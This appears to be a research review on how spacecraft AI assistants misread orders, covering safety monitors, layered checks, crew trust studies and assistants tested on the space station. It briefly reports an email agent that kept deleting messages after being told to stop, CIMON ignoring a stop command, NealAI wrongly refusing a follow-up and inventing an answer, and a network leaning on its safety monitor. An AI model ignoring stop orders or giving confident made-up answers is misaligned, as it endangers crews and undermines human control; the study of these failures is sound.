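The US Air Force Research Laboratory has built a monitor of this type for satellites. *The Safe Trusted Autonomy for Responsible Space Program* (Hobbs, Lyons and colleagues, 2025) describes the work, known as STARS, in which neural networks learned by trial and error to fly around another satellite and inspect it. The monitor checks each action against 14 limits on things such as movement, power, temperature and distance from other objects. It passes safe actions and changes unsafe ones to make them safe. A human operator can set the limits and override the network with prewritten commands.

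The researchers found that a network trained with the monitor switched on could come to rely on it. In risky situations, the network failed to act safely and the monitor had to take over, unless the training penalised the network each time the monitor stepped in. Engineers who train a spacecraft AI with a monitor should therefore also test it in a simulator with the monitor off, to find out how much of its good behaviour comes from the AI itself.

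STARS is good evidence that one monitor can enforce many limits on a learned system at once, but much weaker evidence about misunderstood orders. The mission was hypothetical, the team tested the system in simulation and with drones in place of satellites, and the operator chose among trained networks instead of speaking to them. Hobbs and colleagues did not study how well operators work with the system, leaving that for later.

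Altering a command can also mislead the person who gave it. If the monitor delays the shutdown of the first scrubber and nobody tells the crew member, they may reach into a machine that is still running. The STARS display shows both the action the network chose and the action the satellite took, and a ship's AI would need to report both too.

Another option is a trial run, in which the AI tries its plan in a simulator before sending any commands. It could try several readings of an order and ask a question only if the results differed in a way that mattered. For the scrubbers, the simulator would show the dip in air cleaning if one machine stopped too early. It would miss the burning power converter if it modeled the converter as working normally. There seem to be no published tests of how many misread orders a trial run would catch.

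### A second model as the checker

A second language model could review the first one's plan, and unlike a fixed rule, it might notice a problem nobody had thought of. Suppose each model misreads one order in 100. If their mistakes were unrelated, both would misread the same order once in 10,000 orders. If the second model repeated half of the first one's mistakes, both would misread the same order once in 200.

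Unfortunately, different models tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models gave the same answer when both were wrong. They agreed substantially more often if both were accurate, came from the same developer or shared a base architecture.

Choosing a different kind of AI does not guarantee that it will avoid the same mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with decision models, a cheaper and faster type of AI judge, at grading work against written criteria. The language models repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors, even at a high effort setting. Neither of these studies involved spoken orders, but vague orders seem likely to cause shared mistakes. Two models trained on similar text will both have learned that people who "take down" a machine usually switch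 it off, and both may choose that reading even when the crew member is holding a spanner to unbolt it.

Deng and colleagues had more encouraging results with a system that combines a small classifier, trained on about 2,500 labelled exchanges, with a language model that compares the instruction and the readback item by item. The classifier alone was right 87 per cent of the time, the language model alone 74 per cent, and the two together 91 per cent. The gain came mainly from readbacks with wrong values or other wrong content, where accuracy rose from 72 to 91 per cent.

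The two parts probably helped each other because they had different training and different tasks. A second model on a spacecraft could similarly get information that the first one lacked, such as a maintenance log showing that the laboratory scrubber had been running hot all week. The second model might then choose that scrubber. If the first model had chosen the other machine, the disagreement would be a good reason to ask the crew.

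### Noticing the mistake afterwards

Some misread orders will get past every check, and the AI will carry them out. Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish safe failures from unsafe ones, and recommend planning for recovery as well as prevention. When a train's controls fail, for instance, the train can stop and the railway can take it out of service. But a crew can't shut off the air scrubbers while engineers investigate a fault, because they need the scrubbers to keep the air breathable. For much of a spacecraft, the nearest thing to a safe stop is returning to the last configuration that worked.

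Before acting on the scrubber order, the AI could save the settings of both machines and predict the sensor readings that should follow. For example, the laboratory fan should stop within seconds, and the carbon dioxide level should hold steady. If the readings differed from the prediction, the AI could restore the old settings and tell the crew. This check would expose a jammed valve or a failed switch.

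Comparing readings with the AI's predictions would not expose a misread order that the AI carried out as planned. If the AI took the order to mean the scrubber by the sleeping quarters, that scrubber would stop as predicted and every reading would look right, so the crew would have to notice the mistake. A correction such as "No, the other one" is valuable evidence of a misreading, but it is also a new command that the system can misread. Summer Yue's email agent kept deleting messages after she told it to stop, so at least the word "stop" should trigger a fixed routine outside the language model. Freezing halfway through a swap could leave both scrubbers off, so the routine might have to restore the last working arrangement.

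The time a crew has to notice a misunderstood order varies a great deal. Suppose four people each breathe out a kilogram of carbon dioxide a day in a cabin of 100 cubic metres. With no scrubber working, the carbon dioxide level would rise by roughly 0.7 mmHg an hour. Starting from 2.3 mmHg, the low end of the usual range on the International Space Station, it would reach NASA's limit in about an hour. A crew could well discover the mistake in that time. If the AI has instead left an overheating scrubber running, they may have only minutes.

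Undoing a command can also do damage. If a power converter is failing, restarting the first scrubber would cause another surge. If the AI reverses a command because of a faulty sensor, it has taken an action that nobody ordered, possibly against the crew's wishes. Bloomfield and Rushby discuss recovery as a design principle, but there seem to be no tests of how well an AI can undo a misread order.

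### How much several layers help

Designers would combine several of these methods, and the arithmetic for doing so looks encouraging. Suppose the AI misreads 1 order in 100, a readback exposes 90 per cent of the misreadings, and a rule check blocks 80 per cent. In 10,000 orders the AI makes 100 misreadings. The readback leaves 10 of them, and the rule check leaves 2 of those, so the AI wrongly carries out 1 order in 5,000:

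0.01 × 0.10 × 0.20 = 0.0002

The multiplication is valid only if the layers fail independently, which means the rule check must block the same share of the 10 misreadings the crew missed as of the other 90. It could block 80 of the 100 overall and still block a much smaller share of those 10.

| Of the 10 that pass the readback, the rule check blocks | Misread orders carried out, per 10,000 | Rate |
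|---|---|---|
| 8 (independent layers) | 2 | 1 in 5,000 |
| 4 | 6 | about 1 in 1,700 |
| 0 | 10 | 1 in 1,000 |

In the last row the rule check adds nothing, because it blocks only misreadings that the readback had already exposed.

The scrubber order shows how this could happen. An interpretation that would leave the cabin without clean air sounds alarming when the AI reads it back, and it breaks the rule, so both layers catch it. An interpretation that swaps the right way round but picks the wrong machine sounds sensible to a tired crew member and breaks no rule, and a second model may well produce the same interpretation. Out-of-date records, such as those in the swapped-cable case, can cause the readback, the monitor and the sensor readings all to fail to reveal the error.

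The 90 per cent for the readback is also optimistic, since it matches the best rate for air traffic controllers. If the crew caught only half of the misreadings, as controllers did on the approach to airports, the AI would wrongly carry out 1 in 1,000 orders with independent layers and 1 in 500 at worst. A crew that gave 50 orders a day for three years would give about 55,000. The AI would wrongly carry out 11 of them at a rate of 1 in 5,000, and 110 at 1 in 500. Most of these errors would probably be harmless, like turning down the wrong fan.

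Engineers can't determine which of these figures to expect by testing each layer separately. They would have to run all the layers together on the same set of misunderstood orders, preferably ones that crews gave during real faults, and count how many every layer missed.

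## Experiments with people in simulators and mock habitats

A readback can expose a misread order only if somebody is still listening, and people pay less attention to a machine they trust. Trust is calibrated when it matches how reliable the system is on the task. Crews over-rely on the AI if they follow it when it is wrong. Under-reliance means ignoring it when it is right, which gives the crew extra work and more chances to make mistakes. Over a longer period, a crew member who always leaves the scrubbers to the AI gets worse at running them by hand, and may also stop recognising when a swap is going wrong.

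Over-reliance is easy to miss. Suppose an AI diagnoses 100 faults and gets 80 of them right, and the crew responds as follows.

| | AI right (80 faults) | AI wrong (20 faults) |
|---|---|---|
| Crew follows the AI | 76 | 14 (over-reliance) |
| Crew rejects the AI | 4 (under-reliance) | 6 |

The crew followed 14 of the AI's 20 wrong diagnoses, although its overall rate of agreement with the AI, 90 per cent, sounds reasonable for a fairly good system. To measure over-reliance, researchers need cases in which they know the system is wrong, and many studies of trust have none.

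Most of the experiments also tested advisers. Someone who over-relies on an adviser still has to carry out the wrong recommendation at the controls, and may notice the problem in the process, whereas a crew can over-rely on a primary AI by doing nothing. Amy Pritchett, who heads aerospace engineering at Penn State University, objects to aviation systems that work this way. She argues in Aerospace America's *Professor Amy Pritchett Calls for Team Autonomy to Safeguard Global Airspace* (2026) that people are fundamentally bad at watching for rare failures, and that current designs give them that job.

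### What people report and what they do

Researchers usually measure trust with a questionnaire that Jian and colleagues published in 2000. It has 12 statements, some expressing trust in a system and some distrust, and people rate each on a seven-point scale. The answers help predict safety only if people who report more trust also behave differently.

Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025), in *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, tested this with 17 US Army aviators. Each aviator handled four jobs at once in a simulator: tracking a target, managing resources, monitoring systems and answering radio calls. They could hand any job to the automation, which then did it for them, so in that respect it was more like a primary AI than an adviser. If their performance slipped, a prompt suggested handing the job over. The automation was 70 per cent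 reliable in two of the four trials and 90 per cent in the other two.

Neither the aviators' answers to the questionnaire nor their general tendency to trust technology, which Ranes and colleagues had measured beforehand, predicted how much they used the automation. They used it about equally at both levels of reliability, but much more for some tasks than for others. They handed over resource management in 59 of 68 trials but system monitoring in only 24. They were also more likely to accept a prompt when their workload was high. If astronauts do the same, they will hand the most work to the AI during a serious fault, when they have the least time to check what it does.

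Each trial lasted only about five minutes, though, which gave participants little time to notice the difference between 70 and 90 per cent. With 17 people, the experiment could also easily have missed a modest link between trust and behaviour.

*Adjust for Trust* (2025), which reports experiments outside aerospace, did find a link between trust and reliance. People made a series of decisions with advice from an AI and rated their trust in it throughout. They over-relied most when their trust was at 9 or 10, and under-relied most when it was below 5. Trust had a correlation of 0.50 to 0.78 with over-reliance and −0.74 to −0.90 with under-reliance. These correlations are high partly because they compare averages for decisions grouped by level of trust, which removes most of the variation between people. Trust would predict an individual astronaut's next decision much less accurately.

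The difference in the tasks may explain the conflicting results. Someone considering one piece of advice at a time can act on a feeling of trust, while a pilot handling four tasks at once may hand one over just to reduce the workload. A spacecraft crew would be in both situations at different times.

People may also trust a system for reasons that have little to do with its reliability. In *The Role of Trust and Usability in Enabling Spaceflight Crew Autonomy* (Marquez, Sullivan and Karasinski, 2022), 31 people planned an astronaut's day with Playbook, a NASA scheduling program that marks any activity that breaks a rule. Their trust in it averaged 5.94 out of 7 on Jian's questionnaire. People who found the program more attractive or more efficient tended to trust it more (correlations of 0.69 and 0.64), but trust did not rise with scheduling experience or general willingness to trust machines.

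Playbook worked consistently throughout, so a high score was appropriate. Marquez and colleagues suggest that designers could calibrate trust by making software easier to use. But ease of use would presumably also raise trust in an unreliable system. A crew might trust an AI more than it deserved if it had a pleasant voice and gave quick, fluent answers, and they would have no competing product to compare it with.

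### Daphne-AT in the laboratory

Researchers at Texas A&M University, led by Daniel Selva, have spent several years testing an assistant called Daphne-AT on people dealing with life-support faults. Daphne monitors readings such as oxygen and carbon dioxide, warns the crew when one goes out of range, suggests possible causes and displays a repair procedure for the crew to carry out.

Selva, Josan and colleagues explain in *Virtual Assistant for Anomaly Resolution in Long Duration Exploration Missions* that most of Daphne's answers come from a knowledge graph, a store of linked facts. It has several hundred entries and links covering the equipment, the faults it can develop and the procedures for each fault. The team took most of these from procedures written for NASA's Human Exploration Research Analog (HERA), a sealed habitat at the Johnson Space Center in Houston. Crews of four live there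 for 45 days as if they were travelling to Mars, in what is called an analog mission.

After a pilot study with five people, the team ran its main laboratory experiment with 12 graduate students. Each student tried to resolve five faults in a session with Daphne and five in a session without it. A NASA program simulated the faults, including a failure of the carbon dioxide removal system, and the students worked in a virtual model of the habitat. *Results from First Laboratory Testing of Virtual Assistant Daphne-AT*, by Josan, Dutta and colleagues, gives the averages.

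| | With Daphne | Without Daphne |
|---|---|---|
| Faults resolved, out of five | 4.1 | 2.7 |
| Mental workload | 45.5 | 66.0 |
| Situational awareness | 5.2 | 4.4 |

The students also needed less time when they used Daphne. They rated their own situational awareness, meaning their grasp of what was going on, and the difference in the overall score just missed statistical significance (p = 0.052, against the usual threshold of 0.05). In the later journal article, *Virtual Assistant for Spacecraft Anomaly Resolution* (2025), Josan and colleagues report that two parts of the score did improve: the students understood the situation better and found it less demanding on their attention.

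People with a lighter workload have a better chance of noticing that a recommendation makes no sense. But the students may have felt less busy because they left some of the thinking to Daphne, and the experiment did not test whether they would have caught a wrong diagnosis. More than 70 per cent of them considered Daphne reliable and trustworthy, but such trust is only desirable if Daphne is usually right.

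The students were new to the habitat's equipment, and the faults came from its existing systems. So the experiment is good evidence that an assistant helps beginners find the right procedure for a known fault, but it did not test unanticipated anomalies.

### Daphne-AT in the habitat

The team then took Daphne to HERA, where its first mission ran from October to December 2021. Each of the four crew members worked alone on six fault scenarios, three with Daphne and three without. Later they worked together on six harder scenarios, again with Daphne for half.

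Daphne was meant to take spoken questions, but the team dropped this before the experiment. Dutta, Josan and colleagues (2022), in *Virtual Assistants for Anomaly Treatment*, report that speech recognition was much worse in the habitat than in the laboratory, probably because of echoes. The software also confused words such as "two", "to" and "too", so the team had to add a special dictionary. Early testing in HERA showed that people with their hands full of hardware needed to talk to Daphne without touching anything, and that it needed a wake word to detect when someone was addressing it. Crews in HERA therefore used Daphne without its natural-language interface, so the results there are evidence about an on-screen adviser.

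After the first mission, which had only four participants, Selva and colleagues wrote that all their results so far, from the laboratory and from HERA, showed significant improvements in performance, workload and situational awareness. But after more crews had taken part, Texas A&M Engineering reported that Daphne did not significantly affect how long HERA participants took to resolve faults.

Selva thinks that training and experience account for part of the difference. The HERA participants included NASA engineers and pilots, and they had more time with Daphne and more practice on different faults. Researchers can also show people only a limited number of faults, and someone who has already fixed a blocked filter doesn't need software to suggest it. In an interview with the podcast network TWiT (2025), Selva discussed trust and task complexity as other influences on how much an assistant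 helps.

His explanation is plausible, but the experiments can't confirm it because they differed in too many other ways. The students sat in a laboratory and clicked on a virtual habitat, while the HERA crews handled real hardware and were shut in for weeks. To isolate the effect of experience, the team could run the laboratory version with professionals or the HERA version with newly trained students.

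The result also doesn't prove that Daphne was useless to the professionals. If every mission followed the plan of the first, four crews would have faced only 12 group scenarios with Daphne and 12 without, so few that ordinary variation between crews could hide a moderate benefit.

Accounts differ on how many people took part when Daphne was tested in HERA. Josan (2024), in *Effects of Using a Virtual Assistant on Human Trust in Automation*, counts 16 people in four missions, whereas Texas A&M Engineering counts eight crews of four, or 32 people. A HERA campaign consists of four missions with four people each, according to Space Center Houston's *HERA Groundlink*, so Josan's figure matches one campaign and the university's matches two. The university probably included a later campaign, although it does not name the campaigns. Another HERA project, on crews that plan their own schedules, also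 spanned two campaigns. Marquez (2025) had results from Campaign 6 and was waiting for data from Campaign 7.

Josan's trust figures are harder to interpret. On Jian's questionnaire, the students' overall trust in Daphne averaged 30.67. The HERA participants averaged 25.95 after working alone and 30.60 after working in groups. Josan repeats these numbers in *Evaluation of Trust in a Virtual Assistant Utilized for Enhancing Crew Autonomy*, but neither abstract gives the score's range or explains how she combined the 12 answers.

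If she added up all the answers, after reversing those about distrust, the total could range from 12 to 84. A score of 30 would then mean that people distrusted Daphne, which is hard to reconcile with more than 70 per cent of the students calling it trustworthy. She may instead have counted only the answers about trust, or subtracted the distrust answers from them, and either way 30 would be a better score. Nobody can say whether the crews trusted Daphne a lot or a little without knowing which method she used.

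The differences between the scores don't reveal much either. The students scored about 4.7 points higher than the professionals working alone, but each average has a standard error of about 3, so chance could easily produce a gap of that size. The professionals scored higher in groups than alone, but this may have nothing to do with working together, because the group scenarios were harder and came later, when everyone knew Daphne better.

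The HERA experiment also could not reveal much about loss of skill. The crews dealt with half of their faults without Daphne, which the comparison required, but this also kept them in practice. A Mars crew that used an assistant for every fault would get no such practice for perhaps three years. It would also start with less skill if planners keep to the two years of training that Wu's experts recommend.

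### When the diagnosis is uncertain

When an AI gives the reasons for a conclusion, the crew can check them. An astronaut who is told only "the filter is blocked" has to accept or reject that on faith. If the AI adds "because airflow has dropped and the fan is drawing normal power," she can check both readings herself.

The Texas A&M team has tested explanations in several experiments. In *Effect of Explanations in AI-Assisted Anomaly Treatment for Human Spaceflight Missions* (2022), participants had one session in which Daphne gave only a diagnosis and a recommendation, and another in which it also gave reasons for the diagnosis. *Effects of Explanations and Accuracy on Human Performance and Trust* (2025) varied both the AI's accuracy and what it explained. Varying accuracy is important because an explanation that makes people more willing to follow an AI is harmful when the AI is wrong.

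*Are Explanations Helpful Under Uncertainty?* (Dutta, Josan and colleagues, 2026) describes the newest experiment, which dealt with uncertain diagnoses. Each participant had two sessions. In one, Daphne described in words how likely each cause was. In the other, it gave numbers and a detailed justification. Half of the scenarios in each session had a fairly clear cause.

People did significantly worse when the diagnosis was uncertain, and the detailed explanations improved their performance most in those cases. This suggests that a ship's AI could keep its explanations short when one cause is far more likely than the others, and go into detail when two are similarly likely.

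The detailed version had both numbers and justifications, so Dutta and colleagues can't tell which helped. Numbers alone, such as "Sixty per cent filter, forty per cent sensor", might have been enough, and they take far less time to say. An uncertain diagnosis is also easier to handle than a confident but wrong one. In the uncertain scenarios, Daphne warned people that it might be mistaken. An AI that misunderstands the scrubber order and is 97 per cent sure of its interpretation gives no such warning, and could offer a convincing explanation for switching off the wrong machine.

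The version of Daphne in HERA could not use the crew's observations, but by 2022 Dutta and colleagues were working on one that could ask for them. If the readings fitted both a blocked filter and a broken sensor, for example, it could ask someone to look at the filter and then combine the answer with the data. This might also reduce over-reliance on Daphne, because a crew member who has just inspected the filter has evidence of her own. But the diagnosis would then depend on her answer, which might be no more reliable than Luca Parmitano's about the water in his helmet.

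### Talking to Harmony

A team from Belgium and Romania had more success with speech (Hilgers, Vanderdonckt and Vatavu, 2025, *Human-AI Interaction in Space*). They gave seven people aged 21 to 31 an assistant called Harmony during a two-week stay at the Mars Desert Research Station, a mock Mars base in Utah. To ask Harmony a question, the participants clicked a mouse and spoke. OpenAI's Whisper turned the speech into text, GPT-3.5 wrote an answer, and another program read it aloud.

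They tried Harmony in four sessions, one before the mission and three during it. During the last session, on the twelfth day, they were outdoors in spacesuits and very tired. The researchers gave them situations and had them ask questions in their own words. Some situations were urgent, such as a teammate's dislocated shoulder or a failed water supply, and others were about pancakes or a quiz. Harmony had no control over the station, so a misunderstood question led only to a bad answer.

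The participants rated Harmony on 13 qualities, each from −3 to +3, and every average was above 0.8, the threshold for a positive rating. They were satisfied with its first answer 71 per cent of the time. Hilgers belonged to the crew that tested Harmony, which may have raised the ratings.

Among the 13 ratings, "trust" rose over the mission, while "trustworthiness of content" fell. The questionnaire defines trust as the feeling that one's data are safe and won't be misused, so it has little to do with whether Harmony was right. Trustworthiness of content is how accurate and reliable the information seemed, which is much closer to the trust that matters for safety.

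Hilgers and colleagues also asked participants to rate the quality of each answer and their confidence in it. Answers about purifying water got the lowest quality rating, 1.86 out of 5, but confidence in them was 69 per cent, slightly above the average of 66. Confidence was lowest for the quiz answers, at 58 per cent, although their quality rating was 4.36. It's unclear what participants meant by these percentages. The researchers did not check whether the answers were correct, so neither rating measures accuracy. A crew could give a high rating to instructions for treating a shoulder injury that would make it worse.

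In the recordings, participants took longer to say their questions in each successive session. Hilgers and colleagues think the participants were becoming more careful. If so, some ambiguity may disappear as a crew learns how to talk to its AI. But each session had a different set of questions, and the later ones may have needed more words. The average question ranged from 12 to 30 words, depending on the subject.

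GPT-3.5 was already old when the study came out, and current models would give better answers. The team had first used a model that ran on the base's computer, then switched to GPT-3.5 over the internet because it was faster and gave more relevant answers, but a crew on the way to Mars could not make that switch.

### Pilots who followed bad advice

Aviation researchers have tested over-reliance more directly, by deliberately giving pilots a poor recommendation. In *Beyond Recommendations* (2024), pilots had to choose an airport for a diversion. One group of eight had no AI, and three other groups of eight each had a different version of an AI system.

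In one scenario, the AI recommended Hanover, which was also the airline's preferred airport, but the researchers had designed the scenario so that traffic there was a reason to avoid it. Without AI, one pilot in eight chose Hanover without considering traffic. With the three versions of the AI, six, four and three did. The groups were so small that only the difference between six and one is unlikely to be due to chance.

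The other two scenarios show why the study needed a group without AI. In one of them, nearly all the pilots with AI chose Casablanca, as the AI recommended, although the researchers had expected more disagreement. The pilots without AI mostly chose Casablanca too, so the agreement does not by itself show over-reliance.

The range from six to three suggests that design makes a difference, although a larger experiment would have to confirm it. Small display details also affected the pilots. Many found it hard to ignore some information about braking conditions that the system marked in red, even though they did not think the conditions were serious.

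The pilots in the Hanover scenario could have found the flaw by considering something the AI had not dealt with. A crew member faces a similar task if the AI proposes restarting a pump and has no record that a colleague is working on it. The recommendation may be sound given the information the AI has. An explanation based on the same information wouldn't reveal the problem, so the crew has to ask what information is missing.

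An AI can also fail by not reporting a problem. Yamani (2025) describes a NASA-supported experiment on planning tasks for air taxis, in which the automation is either always right or right 70 per cent of the time. In some of the 70 per cent conditions its errors are false alarms, and in others they are missed problems. People learn to ignore a system that gives false alarms, but misses are dangerous because people take silence to mean that all is well. A misread order usually resembles a miss, because the AI carries out the wrong action and reports success, giving the crew no reason to check.

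### An experiment on misread orders

There seem to be no published experiments in which a spacecraft's AI misreads an order, carries it out and leaves the crew to notice. Daphne and Harmony took no orders that could change the equipment. The Army's simulator let automation act, but the aviators switched it on with a mouse instead of giving it spoken orders that it could misinterpret. The pilots in the diversion study made the final choice themselves.

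Such an experiment would be difficult in an ordinary laboratory. If a participant gives ten orders in a session and the AI misinterprets one, the error rate is 10 per cent. After the first mistake, most people would be on guard and catch more errors than a crew whose AI had worked well for months. At a more realistic rate of one in a hundred, most participants would never encounter an error.

A habitat like HERA would suit the purpose much better. A crew that gave 50 orders a day for 45 days would give 2,250 orders, and if the AI misread one in a hundred, it would make about 22 errors. A campaign of four missions would produce about 90. If the crews caught half of them, researchers could estimate the true detection rate at roughly 40 to 60 per cent, or a somewhat wider range because members of one crew pick up each other's habits. Researchers could also randomly vary the AI's reports, so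 that some named the machine and others only repeated the crew member's words, and compare how many errors crews caught with each kind.

The researchers would need to plant the errors in simulated life-support equipment, where they could not hurt anyone, and record when and how somebody first noticed each one. They should also include orders that look odd but that the AI carries out correctly, to find out how often crews overrule it when it is right. In the last week, they could switch the AI off and have the crew run the scrubbers by hand. Comparing the results with those from the crew's first week, and with those of a crew that never had the AI, would give at least an early measure of lost skill.

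## Assistants used on the space station or being prepared for flight

As far as published work shows, no crew in orbit has lived with an AI that sometimes misreads its orders. Astronauts have used software assistants on the International Space Station since 2005, mostly to hear procedures read aloud, get answers to questions or write reports. An assistant that could both understand ordinary speech and operate equipment has flown only once, on an uncrewed mission.

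| Assistant | Where people used it | What it did | Where it ran |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clarissa | Space station, 2005 | Read procedures aloud and moved through them on request | Laptop on the station |
| CIMON | Space station, from 2018 | Answered questions and displayed instructions | Mostly on Earth |
| Alexa | Artemis I, 2022, no crew aboard | Answered questions about the flight and switched lights | On the spacecraft, with a link to Earth |
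| NealAI | Space station, 2025 | Answered typed questions | On Earth |
| GigaChat | Space station, since late 2025 | Turns spoken notes into reports | Laptop on the station |
| AMAIA | Mock habitats on Earth | Answers questions and carries out orders | Local computer, no internet |
| CMO-DA | Simulations on Earth | Advises on medical problems | Google's cloud in 2025 |

### From Clarissa to Artemis I

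NASA's Ames Research Center developed Clarissa with Xerox, and the astronaut John Phillips first tried it in June 2005. Clarissa read procedures aloud one step at a time, so that someone whose hands were busy didn't have to look at a screen. It recognized about 75 commands built from a vocabulary of some 260 words. Because it listened all the time, it had to distinguish remarks meant for it from those meant for a crewmate. Its developers expected mistakes and let the user undo or correct a misheard command. These errors were easy to reverse because the commands mostly changed only which step Clarissa read next.

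CIMON was a floating ball with a screen for a face, built by Airbus and IBM for the German space agency. Knestel, Mayershofer and colleagues (2025), in *NealAI*, describe its IBM Watson software as rule-based and say it helped astronauts with structured tasks. In its first public test, in November 2018, CIMON played Alexander Gerst a favourite song. When he told it to stop the music, it kept responding as if he wanted more, then complained that he was being mean. The error was harmless, but an order to stop is the one a crew most needs an AI to get right.

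On Artemis I, in late 2022, Lockheed Martin and Amazon sent a version of Alexa around the Moon. Nobody was aboard, so people in Houston spoke to it over the radio link. It answered questions using data from the spacecraft and could switch lights on and off, but its builders kept it separate from the flight control systems. The flight showed that a commercial voice assistant could work near the Moon, but not how a crew would use one or respond to its mistakes.

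NASA had already given software more authority than this, without involving language. In its Autonomous Mission Operations tests of the mid-2010s, a single command started an onboard script that powered up and configured a rack of equipment on the station, which ground controllers normally did with many separate commands. Engineers had written every step of the script by hand. The software could not misinterpret the command, because a coded command has only one meaning, but it also could not help if the rack failed in a way that the script did not cover. A primary AI that takes spoken orders would combine this authority to act with a language model's flexible interpretation, which no system has yet done on a crewed spacecraft.

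### An astronaut questions NealAI

The most detailed account of an astronaut using a language model in orbit comes from the German Aerospace Center and the European Space Agency. From 21 to 24 July 2025, a crew member on the station commanded four robots in a mock Martian landscape in Germany: a humanoid called Justin, a rover called Interact, a large four-legged robot called Spot and a small one called Bert. The astronaut selected commands on a laptop or steered the robots with a joystick and a device that let him feel the forces on a robot's arm.

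NealAI was meant to help when a trained astronaut forgot an instruction. The astronaut typed a question into a chat panel, and a language model on the ground, Mistral Small 3.2, answered in about 4.5 seconds. When he asked how to pick up a sample container, for instance, the answer was to locate the handover station and navigate to it, after which the pick-up command should appear. NealAI could not move a robot, so he had to issue the commands himself.

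A language model has no built-in information about where Justin currently is, so NealAI looks up such facts first. It works in three steps.

It first sorts the question into one of five subjects: a specific robot action, steering by hand, the control screen, the day's goals, or anything more general. For this step, the program gives it information on which robot the astronaut has selected and what that robot can currently do.

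Next, it fetches information on that subject. If the question is about the control screen, the day's goals or steering by hand, it fetches a fixed text. If the question is about a robot action, the model matches it to one entry on the robot's list of actions, and ordinary software then checks whether that action is available. If it isn't, the software supplies the reason, for example that Spot can't walk to the handover station while it is docked. For Justin, which has more complicated tasks, a conventional planning program works out the steps that would make the action possible.

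Finally, the model writes an answer from what it has fetched. It then rereads the answer, without the question, to check that it is about the mission. This check can block off-topic answers, but not incorrect answers about the mission.

Knestel and colleagues tested these steps on the ground with simulated copies of the robots. They wrote most of the questions themselves, added the astronaut's, and had ChatGPT rephrase them. NealAI chose the right subject in 84 per cent of the 3,431 trials with questions that were not about robot actions. In the 2,434 trials with questions about robot actions, it recognised the subject 74 per cent of the time, and when it did, it picked the right action from the list 78 per cent of the time. It got both steps right in 57.7 per cent of these trials.

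That last figure is the most useful for judging a system that takes orders, because such a system must also match a sentence to one action on a list. Of 100 questions about robot actions, NealAI put 26 under the wrong subject, usually the general one. A system built to act might well do nothing in those cases, or ask for clarification. In another 16, NealAI recognised that the question was about an action but picked the wrong one. If those had been orders carried out unchecked, the robot would have done something the astronaut had not asked for.

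NealAI is a question-answering system, and it could often still answer correctly after such mistakes. Its last step gives the model a general list of what the robot can do, regardless of what the system fetched earlier, and its answers about robot actions were right 79 per cent of the time even when it had chosen the wrong subject. A system carrying out a command has no similar last step in which to recover.

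More information did not always help the model. The team repeated the sorting test without the details of the selected robot and its available actions.

| Subject of the question | Sorted correctly with robot details (%) | Without them (%) |
|---|---|---|
| General | 82 | 93 |
| Steering by hand | 71 | 90 |
| Day's goals | 89 | 97 |
| Control screen | 74 | 92 |
| Specific robot action | 74 | 48 |

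When the model was given a list of actions, it tended to treat questions about other things as questions about an action. Knestel and colleagues suspect that the model was too small to handle the extra material, and plan to try a larger one. A ship's AI would need a great deal of information about the state of the ship to interpret an order such as the one about the scrubbers. Engineers would need to test the AI on all kinds of request each time they add information, because the addition may not improve every interpretation.

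In the final ground test, one of the researchers judged NealAI's answers to 387 questions without seeing which subject it had chosen for each. Of the answers, 76 per cent were correct and free of invented facts. The figure was about 86 per cent when NealAI had chosen the right subject and 43 per cent when it had not. When it chose the wrong subject for a question about the control screen, the figure fell to 5 per cent, because the model then had no description of the screen.

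### What went wrong in orbit

The astronaut began the session by asking about five prepared topics in his own words. These matched the subjects NealAI covered, and it answered his questions correctly. He then spent a few minutes asking whatever he liked.

NealAI correctly named Bert and Spot as the robots that resemble dogs. When asked which robot could move the fastest, it wrongly named Bert. The astronaut then asked, "And how fast is that?", and NealAI refused to answer because the question seemed unrelated to the mission. The developers had left earlier messages out of its input because longer inputs had made its answers worse, so it had no context for "that". When asked separately about Bert's speed, it correctly replied that it did not have the information, which means it had named Bert the fastest without data on Bert's speed.

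The refusal matters more for orders than for questions. People often refer back to what they just said, and a system without access to the conversation can't interpret "the other one" or "no, not that". However, restoring the conversation adds text that might make a small model less accurate.

NealAI gave its worst answer when the astronaut asked how to realign the control screen's overlays, the graphics shown on top of the camera picture. It put the question under the wrong subject and made up an answer. An invented instruction could waste a few minutes here but do more damage during a repair to the air supply, especially if it was worded as confidently as the correct answers.

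Afterwards the astronaut rated NealAI on a scale from 0 to 6. He gave it 5 for general information, 4 for information about the robots, 4 for the control screen, 3 for the mission and 3 for overall knowledge. The paper calls the ratings above average, but two of the five are at the midpoint. The 4 for the control screen is hard to interpret because NealAI made up at least one of its answers about the screen. He may have known that answer was wrong and liked the others, or he may never have tried it.

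A session with one astronaut can show that a type of error happens, such as the failed follow-up question, but it can't establish an error rate. If an AI misread one order in 100, an astronaut who gave it 20 orders would have about an 82 per cent chance of seeing no mistakes (0.99^20). An astronaut who saw none would probably overestimate the AI's reliability.

A few minutes are also too short to study trust. The astronaut knew he was testing a prototype and, according to the paper, was keen to explore it, so he asked it awkward questions. Someone who had relied on it for a year would have less reason to ask them. People on the ground could also step in, and no error endangered anyone aboard.

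### GigaChat on the Russian segment

A longer trial is under way in the Russian part of the station. GigaChat, a language model from the Russian bank Sber, arrived on 27 November 2025 with the cosmonauts Sergei Kud-Sverchkov and Sergei Mikayev. Mikayev said before the launch that a laptop would act as the server for three tablets, and that GigaChat would process spoken comments the crew recorded while they worked (TASS, *GigaChat at ISS to be integrated in notebook*, 2025).

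The TASS headline *GigaChat dispatch to ISS to be world's first AI use in space* overstates the project's novelty, since CIMON had reached the station seven years earlier. In the article, Sber's vice president Albert Efimov calls the project only the first step in using AI in the Russian segment.

Accounts of how well GigaChat works differ. Citing Kud-Sverchkov, www1.ru's *Russian neural network GigaChat successfully operates on the ISS* (April 2026) reported that it was already keeping records of radio sessions and preparing messages for the ground, without a link to servers on Earth. The article added that its developers had adapted it to background noise, technical terms and a mixture of Russian and English, so the crew could use it without extra adjustments. But it also said GigaChat was still learning to recognise speech in the station's real conditions.

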